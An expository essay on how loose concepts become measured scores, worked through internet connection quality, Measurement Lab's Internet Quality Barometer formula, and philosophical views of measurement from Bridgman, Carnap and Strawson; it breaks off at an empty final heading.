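# Turning a Vague Concept into a Measured Score: Internet Quality, AI Capability and AI Safety

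## What has to be decided before a loose concept can be measured

Operationalising a concept means specifying the observations and calculations used to measure it. For length and weight, this work was largely finished long ago. Many words of praise lack such a specification. People usually call an internet connection good, or an AI model capable或safe, without having decided what to observe, how much of it is enough, or what to conclude when two observations conflict.

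More tests cannot settle whether one country's internet is better than another's until somebody decides what "better" covers. SpeedSmart's *Internet Speed Index*, a ranking built from tests that people run on the company's app, gives median figures for 5G phones in January 2026. Phones in Kuwait downloaded 136 megabits per second (Mb/s), compared with 111 in Norway, but a message to a server and back took 53 milliseconds (ms) in Kuwait and 31 in Norway. Somebody who downloads large files would therefore prefer the Kuwaiti connection, while somebody who spends the day on video calls would prefer the Norwegian one.

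Cloudflare (2025), which runs a large global network and its own speed test, ranked Spain first in the world "for overall Internet quality". In Cloudflare's data, Spain had the highest average upload speed, 206 Mb/s, and an average download speed above 300 Mb/s. Iceland had the shortest delay on an idle line (13 ms), and Moldova had the shortest on a busy one (73 ms). Spain was in the top ten on all four measures, so its ranking holds if quality means doing well on all four. A gamer who cares only about delay could reasonably rank Iceland or Moldova first.

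People also use "internet quality" to mean the worth of what they find online. The United Arab Emirates had the fastest mobile internet in the world in September 2026, at 681.1 Mb/s, according to figures from the speed-test company Ookla in *Голямо признание за България!* (2026), a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт. Yet Freedom House's internet freedom report *United Arab Emirates* gives the country 14 points of 25 for access, 9 of 35 for limits on content and 5 of 40 for users' rights, and describes disinformation by the authorities and their supporters. Freedom is only one part of what makes online material worth having, but these findings are enough to show that a fast connection can come with poor material. From here on, the worked example uses "internet quality" to mean the quality of the connection.

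### The basic terms and the network measurements

A construct is an attribute that a measure should capture but that nobody can observe directly, such as the quality of a connection. An indicator is an observable quantity used as evidence about the construct, such as the delay of a message. A threshold is the value at which a measurement starts to count as good enough, or as dangerous. For example, a rule that any delay under 50 ms passes would set a threshold of 50 ms. A benchmark is a fixed procedure that yields a score. A composite index is one number calculated from several indicators, using weights that set how much each indicator counts. Measurement Lab's *Internet Quality Barometer Framework* (2025) proposes such an index for connections, the IQB, which runs from 0 to 1.

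Nearly all work on internet connections uses the same three indicators. One is throughput, the amount of data a connection carries per second. Feamster and Livingood (2019) note in *Internet Speed Measurement* that people generally mean throughput when they say "speed". A 1.5-gigabyte film (12,000 megabits) downloads in two minutes at 100 Mb/s and in 40 seconds at 300 Mb/s.

Latency is the delay of a message. Engineers usually time the round trip, because timing one direction would require tightly synchronised clocks at both ends. Suppose an application exchanges twenty messages with a server, each waiting for the answer to the last. The exchange takes 0.6 seconds at 30 ms per round trip and 3 seconds at 150 ms, regardless of how much data the line can carry. Latency also depends on how busy the line is. In Cloudflare's figures, Moldova averaged 15 ms on an idle connection and 73 ms on a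 loaded one, which was still the lowest loaded average in the world.

Packet loss is the share of data packets that never arrive. If a computer sends 1,000 packets and 990 reach their destination, the loss is 1%. Less loss is not always better. TCP, the protocol behind most downloads, uses lost packets to set its sending speed, so some loss is normal on a healthy line. Video services adapt to loss without the viewer noticing. Feamster and Livingood conclude that no single level of loss automatically means poor performance.

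Each of these measurements varies from test to test, so somebody has to reduce thousands or millions of results to one figure. One option is a percentile. The 95th percentile, for example, is the value that 95% of measurements do not exceed. Imagine twenty download tests, of which ten give 20 Mb/s, five give 40, four give 200 and one gives 900. The 50th percentile, or median, is 20 Mb/s, the 75th is 40 and the 95th is 200. The mean is 105 Mb/s, a speed that only five of the twenty tests reached. According to *Internet Quality Barometer (IQB)* (2026), the first test of Measurement Lab's index, the US Federal Communications Commission switched its broadband reports from means to medians in 2016, partly because a single extreme result can change a mean greatly. The index started with the 95th percentile because its designers wanted to approximate what a region's infrastructure can deliver under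 favourable conditions. For latency, where higher values are worse, a high percentile describes the longest delays.

### Three steps, and the concepts that resist them

Exact indicators do not add up to a measured construct. Engineers have had separate written standards for one-way delay, round-trip delay, delay variation and packet loss for years, as *A Method of Evaluating Effect of QoS Degradation on Multidimensional QoE* (2015) lists, and the argument about quality goes on. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the psychologist Norman Bradburn have an account of what else it takes. In its later version, Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016), in *A Theory of Measurement*, divide measurement into three steps:

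1. Characterisation: define the concept, fixing which features belong to it and which do not.
2. Representation: choose a form for the result, such as a number, a ranking or a table, that suits the concept as defined.
3. Procedures: write the rules for getting a result of that form from a particular case.

The steps have to fit one another, and people often revise an earlier one after trying a later one. Counting obese people, for instance, fits a concept of obesity that is all or nothing, but it does not show how obese each person is. A quality score of 8 does not necessarily mean twice the quality of a 4, even though a 200 Mb/s connection can carry twice as much data per second as a 100 Mb/s one. Unless someone can show that such ratios are meaningful for the concept, the scores only rank things.

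Measurement procedures can change a result even when the definition stays the same. Cartwright and Bradburn's earlier draft, *A Theory of Measurement*, describes two American surveys that counted young people as unemployed if they had no job and were looking for one. Young people answered the first survey themselves, while their parents often answered the second. Parents were less likely to say their children were looking for work, so the second survey produced a lower unemployment rate.

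All this is hardest for what Bradburn and colleagues call Ballung concepts, such as poverty, health and disability. They take the word from Otto Neurath, a sociologist and philosopher of the Vienna Circle, who had in mind the German *Ballungsgebiet*, a congested urban area with no clear edge. A Ballung concept combines many features. Its instances resemble one another, often without sharing any single feature, and whether a given feature counts depends on how the concept is being used. By contrast, a pinpoint concept, such as age or the mortality rate, can be defined exactly.

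Cartwright and Bradburn argue that Ballung concepts are hard to measure with a common metric, a shared measure that lets findings from different places and years accumulate. To make such a concept exact, researchers have to drop part of its meaning. Those with different purposes drop different parts, so they end up with different exact concepts under the same name. A trial of a drug for a neurological disease may measure "quality of life" by mobility, while a trial of a painkiller may measure it by pain. Their results then can't show which treatment improved quality of life more.

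Their example of American PhD programmes shows how hard the problem is to solve. The National Research Council wanted to avoid the reputation scores that critics disliked in earlier rankings, so it surveyed academics about twenty objective characteristics of a good programme and turned the answers into weights. The resulting ratings clashed with widely held views of many programmes, and the council added a second measure that reintroduced reputation.

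Internet quality may be a Ballung concept, but its loose start does not prove it. Bradburn and colleagues point out that temperature also began as a rough notion and turned out to be a precise quantity. The network indicators are related to some extent, since under TCP, throughput falls as latency rises. But the engineer Jana Iyengar, in *The Internet Exists In Its Use*, gives a good reason to doubt that they reflect a single quantity. He argues that people experience the internet only through the applications they use, which differ in what they need and keep changing. If he is right, research on networks will not reveal a single precise quantity behind internet quality, as physics did for temperature, and somebody will have to choose what the score should measure.

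### The three steps applied to internet quality

The first step is characterisation, and internet quality can be characterised in many ways. In *Measuring the quality of Internet access*, Tulyev (2016) asked a mailing list of network operators whether anyone could measure it. The reply began "First, *define* 'quality'" and asked whether he meant bandwidth to a test server, bandwidth to popular websites, delay, or variation in delay. Regulators may use a different definition. The German speed tests in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Breitbandmessung Jahresbericht 2024 2025* show whether providers deliver the bandwidth in the customer's contract, so a slow line passes if it is as fast as the contract promised. *Meaningful Connectivity*, a proposal from the Alliance for Affordable Internet (A4AI), also includes the user's device, data allowance and frequency of connection. It criticises the usual count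 of people online for treating someone who opens WhatsApp once a month on an old mobile network the same as someone who runs a business from home on fibre.

For representation, Bradburn and colleagues find three common strategies with Ballung concepts. One is to keep a single exact feature and let the rest go, as speed rankings do. Another is to report a table of indicators. The remaining strategy is to merge the indicators into an index, which makes every pair of cases comparable at the price of weights that are often hard to justify. A table keeps more of the meaning, but comparison suffers. SpeedSmart's medians for four countries show how:

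| Country | Download (Mb/s) | Upload (Mb/s) | Latency (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 139.58 | 25.97 | 35 |
| Kuwait | 136.13 | 25.31 | 53 |
| Norway | 110.51 | 17.35 | 31 |
| United States | 98.86 | 12.56 | 41 |

On every column, Bulgaria beats Kuwait and the United States, and Norway beats the United States. The other three pairs have no order, because each country does better on at least one column. Mathematicians call this a partial ordering. Bradburn and colleagues hold that in such mixed cases there is often no fact of the matter about which case ranks higher. They attribute this to the concept, not the measure. They do allow some rankings beyond those the strict rule gives, for example where the differences on most indicators are large. This may apply to Bulgaria and Norway, since Bulgaria leads in both speeds and trails by 4 ms. The order of Kuwait and Norway is much less clear.

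The measurement procedure then has to match the chosen definition of the concept, and even routine data cleaning can break that match. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2024) measures internet quality by download speed, which it calls a common practice. It took nearly 100 million Ookla tests from six Brazilian cities and removed every test that showed 0 Mb/s, since these are typically failed tests. Removing them is sensible if quality means the capacity of a working line, but if it includes reliability, some of those zeros may be relevant evidence. Reliability does matter to users. In the field survey behind *Connecting the Unconnected* (2025), speeds were adequate for browsing and social media, but people were dissatisfied because the service kept dropping out during the day. Average speeds can also hide differences in reliability. *Quality of Coverage (QoC)* (2025) describes mobile locations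 with equivalent average throughput, although the connection stays usable for shorter stretches in one of them.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and multidimensionality

"Loose" has covered several different faults so far, and they need different repairs.

A concept is vague when it has no sharp boundary. A delay of 30 ms is fine for a video call and a delay of two seconds is far too long, but no particular millisecond in between turns a good connection into a bad one. Someone has to choose a threshold and give reasons for it, because more precise timing can't supply one. This can be the last and hardest part of the work. When A4AI published its standard, it had already settled on the four components and how to collect the data, but the minimum download speed was still written as "X Mbps", and field research in four countries was still to come.

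An ambiguous term has several meanings, and setting a threshold does not settle which one is intended. Internet "speed" is ambiguous in this way. Fixed connections in the United States averaged 306.86 Mb/s in May 2026, according to Ookla data in SlashGear's *Where Are The Fastest Internet Speeds In 2026?* (2026). On Netflix's index for 2025, the best American provider averaged 3.37 Mb/s, as did the best in Britain, Canada and South Korea, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix reveals highest-performing ISPs of 2025* (2026). Both figures may be right, because Ookla tests how fast the line can download, while Netflix reports the speed of its own streams in the evening peak. General-purpose tests also differ from one another. According to Measurement Lab, Ookla opens several connections at once, Measurement Lab's own test opens one, and Cloudflare measures within its own network. Saying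 which meaning is intended resolves the ambiguity. Averaging the different measures only hides it, just as averaging the Emirates' speed and freedom score would hide the difference between them.

Even if everyone agreed on one meaning of "speed", Measurement Lab objects that a standard speed test would still measure only part of a connection's quality, because connections are good or bad in several respects. This multidimensionality becomes a problem when the respects conflict. For example, when network engineers enlarge the buffers that hold waiting packets, fewer packets are lost, but those in the queue arrive later. Whether quality has improved depends on how much a lost packet matters compared with a late one, and defining the two terms doesn't settle that. Somebody has to name the use the connection is for, set weights, or report the indicators separately and accept that some connections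 can't be ranked against each other. Naming a broad use such as streaming video may not be enough. In Iyengar's example, a person watching a film from start to finish may not mind a slow start, while a person looking for one moment in a video minds every restart and cares less about picture quality.

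## How the Internet Quality Barometer produces a score

When Measurement Lab designed the IQB, it named six uses of an internet connection and set weights for merging the results into one number that describes a region or a network. The number is intended mainly for policymakers and advocates, who need to know where investment would improve people's connections.

### Why Measurement Lab wanted to replace speed

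Speed tests date from the early commercial internet, when people mainly loaded web pages and transferred large files, so measuring throughput made sense. Video calls and online games have since made other properties important, but the basic design of the tests has hardly changed. Providers still advertise their plans by speed, and regulators still define broadband by throughput. Measurement Lab objects that this puts too much emphasis on optimising networks for bandwidth.

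It can also mislead customers. *Consumer-Driven Design and Evaluation of Broadband Labels* (Choy, Young and colleagues, 2023) describes people whose lines were much faster for downloading than for uploading. When everyone began working and studying from home during the Covid-19 pandemic, their download speeds stayed roughly the same, but their upload speeds became poor and video calls suffered. Choy and colleagues suspect that some of these customers paid for faster downloads when they should have switched to a service with better uploads.

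Because speed tests work in different ways, their results often conflict, and so do the broadband maps built from them. Measurement Lab decided to use several tests and compare them instead of declaring one the standard. If three tests that measure throughput differently all find a connection fast enough for gaming, it probably is, but the evidence is weaker if only one does.

Earlier work had already described connections by their uses. Cloudflare's *Measuring network quality to better understand the end-user experience* announced a format called Aggregated Internet Measurement, developed with Measurement Lab, which describes quality in terms of uses that need particular kinds of performance and keeps the detailed data for engineers. According to Measurement Lab's announcement of the IQB, there was still no clear way to fit the many existing datasets and methods together.

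### The credit score and the Nutri-Score as models

Measurement Lab wanted a figure that was as easy to quote as a connection speed but combined several factors, and it modeled this figure on two existing ratings. Banks use credit scores to summarize how creditworthy a person is, and the Nutri-Score on food packets summarizes nutritional value as a letter from A to E. Both are rough overall ratings, and in Measurement Lab's view both rest on agreement among experts about which factors count and how to combine them.

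Measurement Lab also liked that people can look up how the Nutri-Score works. Users can see where a rating comes from, and experts can criticise the formula and propose a better one. Measurement Lab wants experts to improve the IQB this way, much as technical bodies revise internet standards, and wants every published score to include a version number. A region with different priorities can make its own version, which only has to pass a review for objections.

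The credit score also influenced the IQB's display. Credit scores used to appear as a single number on a dial, and later appeared as a ring showing what went into the number. The IQB's main chart likewise shows each component, sized by its weight, and how far that component falls short of the target.

Measurement Lab calls the IQB "a sieve" for coarse public data rather than "a finely tuned measurement tool". It also admits that it could have talked more with the organisations that build similar ratings in other fields.

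### Where the six uses came from

The IQB has three tiers. The top tier holds the use cases, the activities a good connection should support: web browsing, video streaming, audio streaming, video conferencing, online backup and gaming. The middle tier holds the network requirements of each activity, and the bottom tier holds the datasets used to check whether a region meets them. Measurement Lab designed the tiers from the top down, starting from what people want to do, but the score is calculated in the opposite order, starting from the datasets.

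The IQB defines "quality" by a list of six activities, which Measurement Lab took from research on consumer labels at Carnegie Mellon University. In January 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed that providers show a standard label wherever they sell broadband, and the researchers surveyed customers about what it should contain. Measurement Lab used their preliminary report, which proposed separate ratings of performance and reliability for each of the six activities. The Benton Institute's *A Consumer-Driven Broadband Label Design* (2022) summarises that report.

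The survey gives a good reason for rating activities. Most participants could not say how much packet loss would noticeably spoil a video call, and many did not know what packet loss was. One wrote, "What I want to know is would the service support my uses." But Choy and colleagues found that between 65% and 75% of each group wanted the raw numbers alongside ratings. They warn that any simplified measure loses important information, because a service that is excellent for video streaming can be terrible for gaming. The proposed label kept such differences visible by rating each activity separately, whereas the IQB averages its six activity ratings. The IQB's basic requirements also omit outages, although participants said they cared most about reliability, cost and speed.

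Some experts Measurement Lab consulted objected that the choice of activities was somewhat arbitrary. They saw the six activities as stand-ins for technical properties, such as whether an application needs interaction or moves large amounts of data. Choy and colleagues had left open which activities would best represent people's experience.

The objection has some force, because the way the list divides activities affects how much each one counts. If each activity counts equally, the two kinds of streaming make up a third of the score. Merging them would reduce streaming to a fifth and raise every other activity from a sixth to a fifth, even if the networks stayed the same. A list of technical properties would have the same problem, but it would make clear what each item was supposed to contribute.

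Other experts thought the categories were too broad to yield specific requirements, as Iyengar's example of the two film viewers suggests. Measurement Lab replied that policymakers understand "video conferencing" better than technical terms, and that the next tier can set precise requirements. It reports that participants eventually accepted this. This explains why the list uses familiar activities, but other familiar activities could have worked too.

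The list of use cases depends on who will use the score. In his Measurement Lab slides, *The Internet Quality Barometer (IQB) Framework & the Way Forward for Education*, Sermpezis drops gaming from the education version and adds labs and group video conferencing. He also asks who the experts for this version would be, since teachers may not have the technical knowledge to say what their schools need from a network.

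### From activities to data

Each of the six activities has four basic requirements: download throughput, upload throughput, latency and packet loss. Measurement Lab surveyed experts to set two thresholds for each activity's requirements, one for minimum quality and one for high quality. This gives 24 conditions for a high-quality connection. The published calculation uses the high-quality thresholds, but the same steps would work with the minimum ones.

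The bottom tier can use any suitable dataset. Measurement Lab suggests starting with its own Network Diagnostic Tool (NDT), Cloudflare's tests and Ookla's published aggregates, because their results are openly available. A dataset's weight can vary by activity. For example, a test designed for interactive applications should count more for gaming than for backup. A known weakness can also lower a dataset's weight for every activity. NDT's packet loss figure reflects how BBR, its method for controlling sending rate, handles loss, so Measurement Lab recommends giving that figure less weight.

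Some tests already combine several measurements into a single rating. Apple's network responsiveness test, for instance, returns "Low", "Medium" or "High". The IQB treats such a rating as both a dataset and an extra requirement with its own weight.

The software so far appears simpler than the design. The documentation for the project's code, also titled *Internet Quality Barometer (IQB)*, describes a pipeline that takes its measurements from NDT. Since there is no second dataset to compare with NDT, a region either passes or fails each requirement.

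### The formula

The calculation starts by reducing each dataset's results for a region to one value per measurement, the 95th percentile. Ohlsen, Sermpezis and Newcomb (2025), in *Poster*, a short conference paper on the IQB, then set out a pass-or-fail step and three weighted averages. In their formula, u stands for a use case, r for a requirement, d for a dataset, S for a score and w for a weight:

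1. Each dataset passes or fails. S(u,r,d) is 1 if the dataset's value meets the threshold and 0 if it doesn't.
2. The requirement score averages the datasets: S(u,r) = (Σ w(u,r,d) × S(u,r,d)) ÷ (Σ w(u,r,d)), summed over d.
3. The use-case score averages the requirements: S(u) = (Σ w(u,r) × S(u,r)) ÷ (Σ w(u,r)), summed over r.
4. The IQB score averages the use cases: S = (Σ w(u) × S(u)) ÷ (Σ w(u)), summed over u.

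The weights are whole numbers from 0 to 5. Because each step divides by the sum of the weights, only their proportions matter. Three datasets with weights of 1, 1 and 2 contribute 25%, 25% and 50% of a requirement score.

The first step ignores how far a measurement is above or below the threshold. High-quality audio streaming, for example, requires a download speed of 50 Mb/s, so a dataset showing 49 Mb/s for a region scores 0, the same as one showing 5 Mb/s, while 50 and 500 Mb/s both score 1. The fractions in the final score come entirely from averaging these ones and zeros.

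Measurement Lab uses a cut-off of 0.7 to decide whether the available data indicate a high-quality experience. Scores of 0.7 or higher meet it. The same cut-off applies to individual requirements, use cases and the whole IQB score. It doesn't change the values that are averaged at the next level, so a requirement that scores 0.5 misses the cut-off but still adds half of its weight to the use case score.

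A score can fall below 1 because the datasets all show a region failing the same requirements or because their results conflict, and the formula treats both cases alike. Suppose two equally weighted datasets cover two regions, and each region is scored for video conferencing, where all four requirements have the same weight. In the first region, both datasets show that the download and upload requirements are met but the latency and packet loss requirements are not. In the second, one dataset shows that all four requirements are met and the other shows that none are. Both regions score 0.5.

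### How much each requirement counts

To set the requirement weights, Measurement Lab asked experts how much each measurement matters for each activity. A rating of 1 meant "it doesn't matter at all", and 5 meant "it's the only metric that matters". Ohlsen and colleagues give the resulting weights:

| Use case | Latency | Packet loss | Download | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
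| Online backup | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Video conferencing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Audio streaming | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Video streaming | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Web browsing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Packet loss has the same weight for every activity, so the activities differ only in their other three weights and their thresholds. The weight for upload speed varies most, from 1 for audio streaming to 4 for video conferencing, backup and gaming.

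For gaming, latency has a weight of 5, the only 5 in the table, and the other three requirements each have a 4. Those 4s conflict with the 5, which, taken literally, would mean that only latency matters to a gamer. The formula divides each weight by the total of 17, so latency makes up 29% of the gaming score. Its share is about the same for video streaming and slightly higher, at 31%, for web browsing, where its weight is only 4.

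With one dataset and the four basic requirements, a region that fails the latency requirement for gaming but passes the other three scores 12/17, or 0.71. Under the 0.7 rule, that score would indicate a high-quality gaming experience, even though the region failed the requirement that experts rated most important.

### A worked example: video streaming

Measurement Lab illustrates the calculation with video streaming and four imaginary datasets. Datasets A, B and C contain the usual measurements, while D gives a summary rating like Apple's. The example uses these results:

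| Requirement | A | B | C | D | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download | pass | pass | fail | – | 4 |
| Upload | pass | pass | fail | – | 2 |
| Latency | pass | fail | pass | – | 4 |
| Packet loss | fail | fail | pass | – | 4 |
| Summary rating | – | – | – | pass | 4 |

These results show how the formula works, but they are invented and do not follow from the sample measurements earlier in the example, which would pass every threshold.

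For latency, datasets A and B each have a weight of 0.25, and C has a weight of 0.5. A and C pass, so the latency score is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, which is above the cut-off. The same weights apply to packet loss, where only C passes, so the score is 0.5. Dataset D passes and needs no averaging, so it counts as 1.

Multiplying these three scores by their weights gives 4 × 0.75 = 3, 4 × 0.5 = 2 and 4 × 1 = 4, a total of 9. The five weights add up to 18. Measurement Lab assumes scores for download and upload instead of calculating them from the table, and gets a use-case score of 0.72. Since 0.72 × 18 is about 13, download and upload together must contribute about 4. Scores of two thirds each would give that total, because 4 × 2/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 4. The table also gives two thirds for each if A, B and C count equally. The use-case score is then 13/18, or 0.72, which indicates high-quality video streaming.

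Now suppose that the dataset weights for latency also apply to download and upload. A and B pass both requirements and C fails both, so each scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The calculation becomes:

(4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.5 + 4 × 1) ÷ 18 = 12/18 = 0.67

This is below 0.7, so the verdict is reversed, even though every dataset's passes and failures are unchanged. If A and B share the remaining weight, the verdict changes once C counts for more than 40% of the download and upload scores. Without dataset D, even the published version falls to about 9/14, or 0.64, which is also below 0.7.

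The last step averages the six use-case scores. Measurement Lab gives each a weight of one sixth in its example, so a single result has little effect on the IQB score. If dataset B passed latency for video streaming instead of failing it, the video-streaming score would rise by 0.06 and the IQB score by less than 0.01.

Equal weights also mean that gaming counts as much as web browsing. Among the fixed-broadband customers in the first survey by Choy and colleagues, 97% browsed the web and 13% played multiplayer games online. About 62% of all respondents were 65 or older, so the survey probably understates gaming in the wider population. *Internet Quality Barometer (IQB)*, the paper that first tested the index, suggests examining profiles that give gaming less weight in places where basic connectivity is the main concern.

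### The choices between the word and the number

To get from "quality" to a score such as 0.72, Measurement Lab had to choose:

- whom the score is for, and whether it describes a household, a network or a region
- what "quality" covers, which in the IQB is how well a connection supports certain activities
- which activities to include
- which network measurements to require for each activity
- where to set the thresholds for minimum and high quality, and which of the two to use in the score
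- which datasets to accept as evidence
- which percentile of a dataset should represent a whole region
- whether a near miss should earn anything, or only a pass
- how much weight to give each dataset, each requirement and each activity
- whether good results on one requirement or activity can make up for bad results on another
- what final score is high enough to count as high quality

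## Does an exact definition capture the concept or replace it?

Together, these choices give "internet quality" an exact definition, which is whatever the formula returns. A critic may still object that the formula gets quality wrong. The American physicist Percy Bridgman proposed a view of concepts under which that objection makes no sense.

### Bridgman's operationalism

Bridgman studied extreme pressures at Harvard, and his apparatus reached levels at which every known gauge broke down. He had to invent new gauges, so he had a practical reason to wonder what "pressure" meant where no existing instrument could measure it. Einstein's special relativity gave him another reason to question what physical concepts meant. Physicists had assumed they knew what it meant for two distant events to happen at the same time, until Einstein showed that nobody had specified how to determine this.

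The philosopher Hasok Chang tells this history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). Bridgman concluded in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that any concept means "nothing more than a set of operations", a view philosophers call operationalism.

His main example was length. We can measure a table by laying a rod along it and counting. A rod can't reach the Moon, so astronomers time how long light takes to get there and back. Nobody can wait for a signal to return from a distant star, so astronomers infer its distance through a longer chain of reasoning. Bridgman held that length measured with rods and length measured with light are two concepts and, strictly, should have separate names. He allowed physicists to use one name if both operations gave the same numbers wherever both were possible. But he saw this agreement as a practical reason for sharing the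 name, and doubted that it proved both operations measured a single quantity.

### Are speed tests measuring the same thing?

Speed tests differ in much the same way as rods and light signals. *A Comparative Analysis of Ookla Speedtest and Measurement Labs Network Diagnostic Test* (MacMillan, Mangla and colleagues, 2022) compares the two most popular ones. The Network Diagnostic Test (NDT) uses a single connection for ten seconds, usually to a server outside the customer's own network, and reports the average speed over the whole period. Ookla uses several connections, usually to a nearby server that may belong to the customer's provider, and discards the slower readings.

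In the laboratory, where the researchers set the line's capacity, the two tests mostly agreed except at high latency. On a 100 Mb/s line, NDT's result fell to 90 Mb/s when a round trip took 100 ms and to 83 Mb/s at 200 ms, while Ookla's did not drop until the round trip exceeded 400 ms. At 500 ms, Ookla's result was 87 Mb/s and NDT's was 31 Mb/s. A connection starts slowly and takes longer to build up speed when round trips are longer. NDT includes that slow start in its average, while Ookla discards most of it.

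Under Bridgman's rule, the two tests could share the name "speed" on short paths but not on long ones. In April 2022, round trips exceeded 200 ms in 11.5% of NDT tests from Brazil and 1.5% of those from the United States, so the choice of test could affect a comparison between the two countries even if their lines were equally fast.

Fast.com tests the connection to Netflix's servers, and Netflix's *Now Available Globally* presents it as a way for customers to check the download speed they get from their provider. In his slides *FAST.com* (2017), the Netflix engineer Sergey Fedorov distinguishes this test from Netflix's ranking of providers, which covers the streaming of Netflix's own films. Bridgman would count these two measures as two more concepts.

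On his view, none of these tests can be a wrong measure of speed, because there is no single speed for them to measure. Measurement Lab has taken a similar position, and MacMillan and colleagues quote its statement that its test and Ookla's "measure fundamentally different things". They agree, but point out that people use the results for the same purposes. The US Congress had committed $43.5 billion to internet infrastructure, and officials were asking residents to run speed tests to help show which areas qualified. An official with two conflicting results for a town still has to decide which one is relevant to the town's claim.

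### Too many concepts and no errors

The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that operationalism would multiply concepts without end. Science tries to explain many phenomena with a few connected concepts, and a separate concept for every procedure would make that impossible. Measurement Lab's *NDT (Network Diagnostic Tool)* lists separate names for data from different versions of the test, such as web100 for the original, which ran from 2009 to 2019. Separate names are sensible, but a strict operationalist would need a separate concept for each version, and would have to divide speed tests even further. MacMillan and colleagues found that some Ookla servers consistently gave speeds 10% lower than others. If every difference in procedure makes a new concept, each server might need its own.

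A second objection is that under operationalism, a measuring procedure cannot be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Donald Gillies with the point that if a procedure defines a concept, it is valid by definition, so there is no point in asking whether it is valid. Yet people do find errors in measuring procedures. MacMillan and colleagues found a bug in the upload speed that NDT showed its users, so they used the server's records instead. Under strict operationalism, the faulty figure was what "NDT upload speed" meant. They could call it a bug only because they had an idea of upload speed that did not depend on that figure.

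A mismatch between the user's figure and the server's is an error only if both are supposed to measure the same thing. An operationalist could reply that they only compared two operations, but that comparison alone doesn't show an error. *Operationism again* gives the reverse case, in which a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly may both read 37. The match means nothing without a concept that relates the two readings.

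In 1938 Bridgman admitted that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He accepted calculations and mental acts as operations, and allowed theoretical concepts that connect to measurements only indirectly, such as the stress inside a solid body. By 1953 he said he abhorred the word "operationalism" and felt he had created a Frankenstein. Later psychologists used operational definitions more modestly, as provisional tools for studying something they did not yet fully understand. Chang thinks Bridgman's warnings are still useful when people extend a concept to new cases.

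Cloudflare Radar's *Internet Quality Index (IQI)* estimates quality from measurements against a set of Cloudflare and third-party targets. Its name is nearly the same as the Internet Quality Barometer's, but it uses a different measurement procedure, so readers shouldn't assume the two agree without checking.

### Carnap's explication

Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, instead treated an exact definition as a replacement for the inexact concept. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he called this replacement "explication", and he did not claim that the old and new concepts mean the same. Because the old concept is inexact, we can't say exactly whether the new one is correct, but we can judge how well it serves its purpose. For instance, people once called whales fish. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept of fish that excluded whales, and it was more useful to them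 because they could state many more general truths about the animals that remained.

Carnap gave four criteria for a good replacement:

1. Similarity: people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old concept, though large differences are allowed.
2. Exactness: the rules for using it fit it into a well-connected system of scientific concepts.
3. Fruitfulness: it helps to state many general laws.
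4. Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three criteria permit.

The IQB only partly matches what people mean by good internet. It covers six activities people want a connection for, but leaves out the outages they complain about. How well it matches also depends heavily on the choice of percentile. In *Internet Quality Barometer (IQB)*, the first test of the index, nearly every country scored very high at the recommended 95th percentile. The United States had a perfect score at the 75th percentile and Zambia at the 90th, so the two tie at the 95th, though hardly anyone would say that people in both countries have equally good internet. At the 75th percentile, several countries in Africa and Central Asia scored much lower, which is closer to what people usually mean.

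The published definition of the IQB score is inexact in places. Measurement Lab gives the latency threshold for high-quality gaming as 50 ms in its main table and 1 ms in the appendix. With only one dataset, a region that has a latency of 30 ms and meets every other requirement scores 1 for gaming by the main table and 0.71 by the appendix, which changes its overall IQB score by about 0.05. The upload threshold for high-quality web browsing is listed as "other", and the download threshold for video streaming is a tie between 50 and 100 Mb/s.

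The percentile is unclear too, because Measurement Lab applies the 95th to packet loss as well as speed. Under a literal reading, a region passes on speed if its fastest 5% of tests are fast enough, but passes on packet loss only if about 95% of its tests are good enough. The first test of the index describes the 95th percentile as the best observed performance, which for packet loss and latency would have to mean the lowest values. Whoever writes the software has to choose a reading, and each gives a slightly different concept. These faults are easy to repair, and doing so would make the IQB much more exact than the word it replaces.

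It is too early to judge whether the index is fruitful in Carnap's sense, which means helping to state general laws. So far it has produced descriptions. For example, more than half of countries have a perfect score for web browsing at the 75th percentile, while only about 10% have one for gaming. Plotting a region's score at different percentiles can also show how far apart its best and worst connections are. These descriptions may well help policymakers, but nobody has yet found a law that uses the IQB score, and the separate measurements may turn out to be more useful for stating one.

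The IQB is less simple than it first appears. Each step is an ordinary weighted average, but computing high-quality scores from three datasets requires somebody to supply 126 numbers plus the percentile: 24 thresholds, 24 requirement weights, six activity weights, and three dataset weights for each of the 24 requirements. A median download speed needs only the percentile. However, Carnap ranked simplicity last and would accept the extra numbers if they made the concept fruitful enough.

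### Strawson's objection

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson thought explication could miss the point. In an essay for *The Philosophy of Rudolf Carnap* (1963), he imagined someone who says he wishes he understood the human heart and is given a physiology textbook. The book may be excellent, but it does not help him. Strawson objected that someone puzzled by an everyday concept needs to see how that concept works, and that offering a new concept built for science changes the subject.

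Suppose the residents of a town say their internet is bad because it drops out every afternoon. An official tells them it is good because the town's IQB score is 0.9. The official has answered a different question, because the score has no requirement about outages.

Carnap replied in the same volume that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes, but that special tools do better at particular jobs. People can use an exact definition for one job and keep the ordinary concept for others. An agency that must compare 200 regions cannot interview everybody in them, and even a partial score may help it decide where to look first. This is a good answer as long as the agency remembers that the score does not capture the whole concept.

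Another reply is that a subject can survive a change of definition if the new concept does the same job. Philosophers who work on "conceptual engineering", the deliberate improvement of concepts, often defend revisions this way. If people talk about internet quality in order to decide where investment would help, then an exact score that guides investment well is still about internet quality. Strawson's objection then becomes easier to test, by checking whether the score leads to the decisions people wanted the word for. It would not do so for the town with the afternoon outages, but Measurement Lab could add a requirement about outages, and the objection would then be much weaker, at least for this complaint.

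### How thermometers and temperature corrected each other

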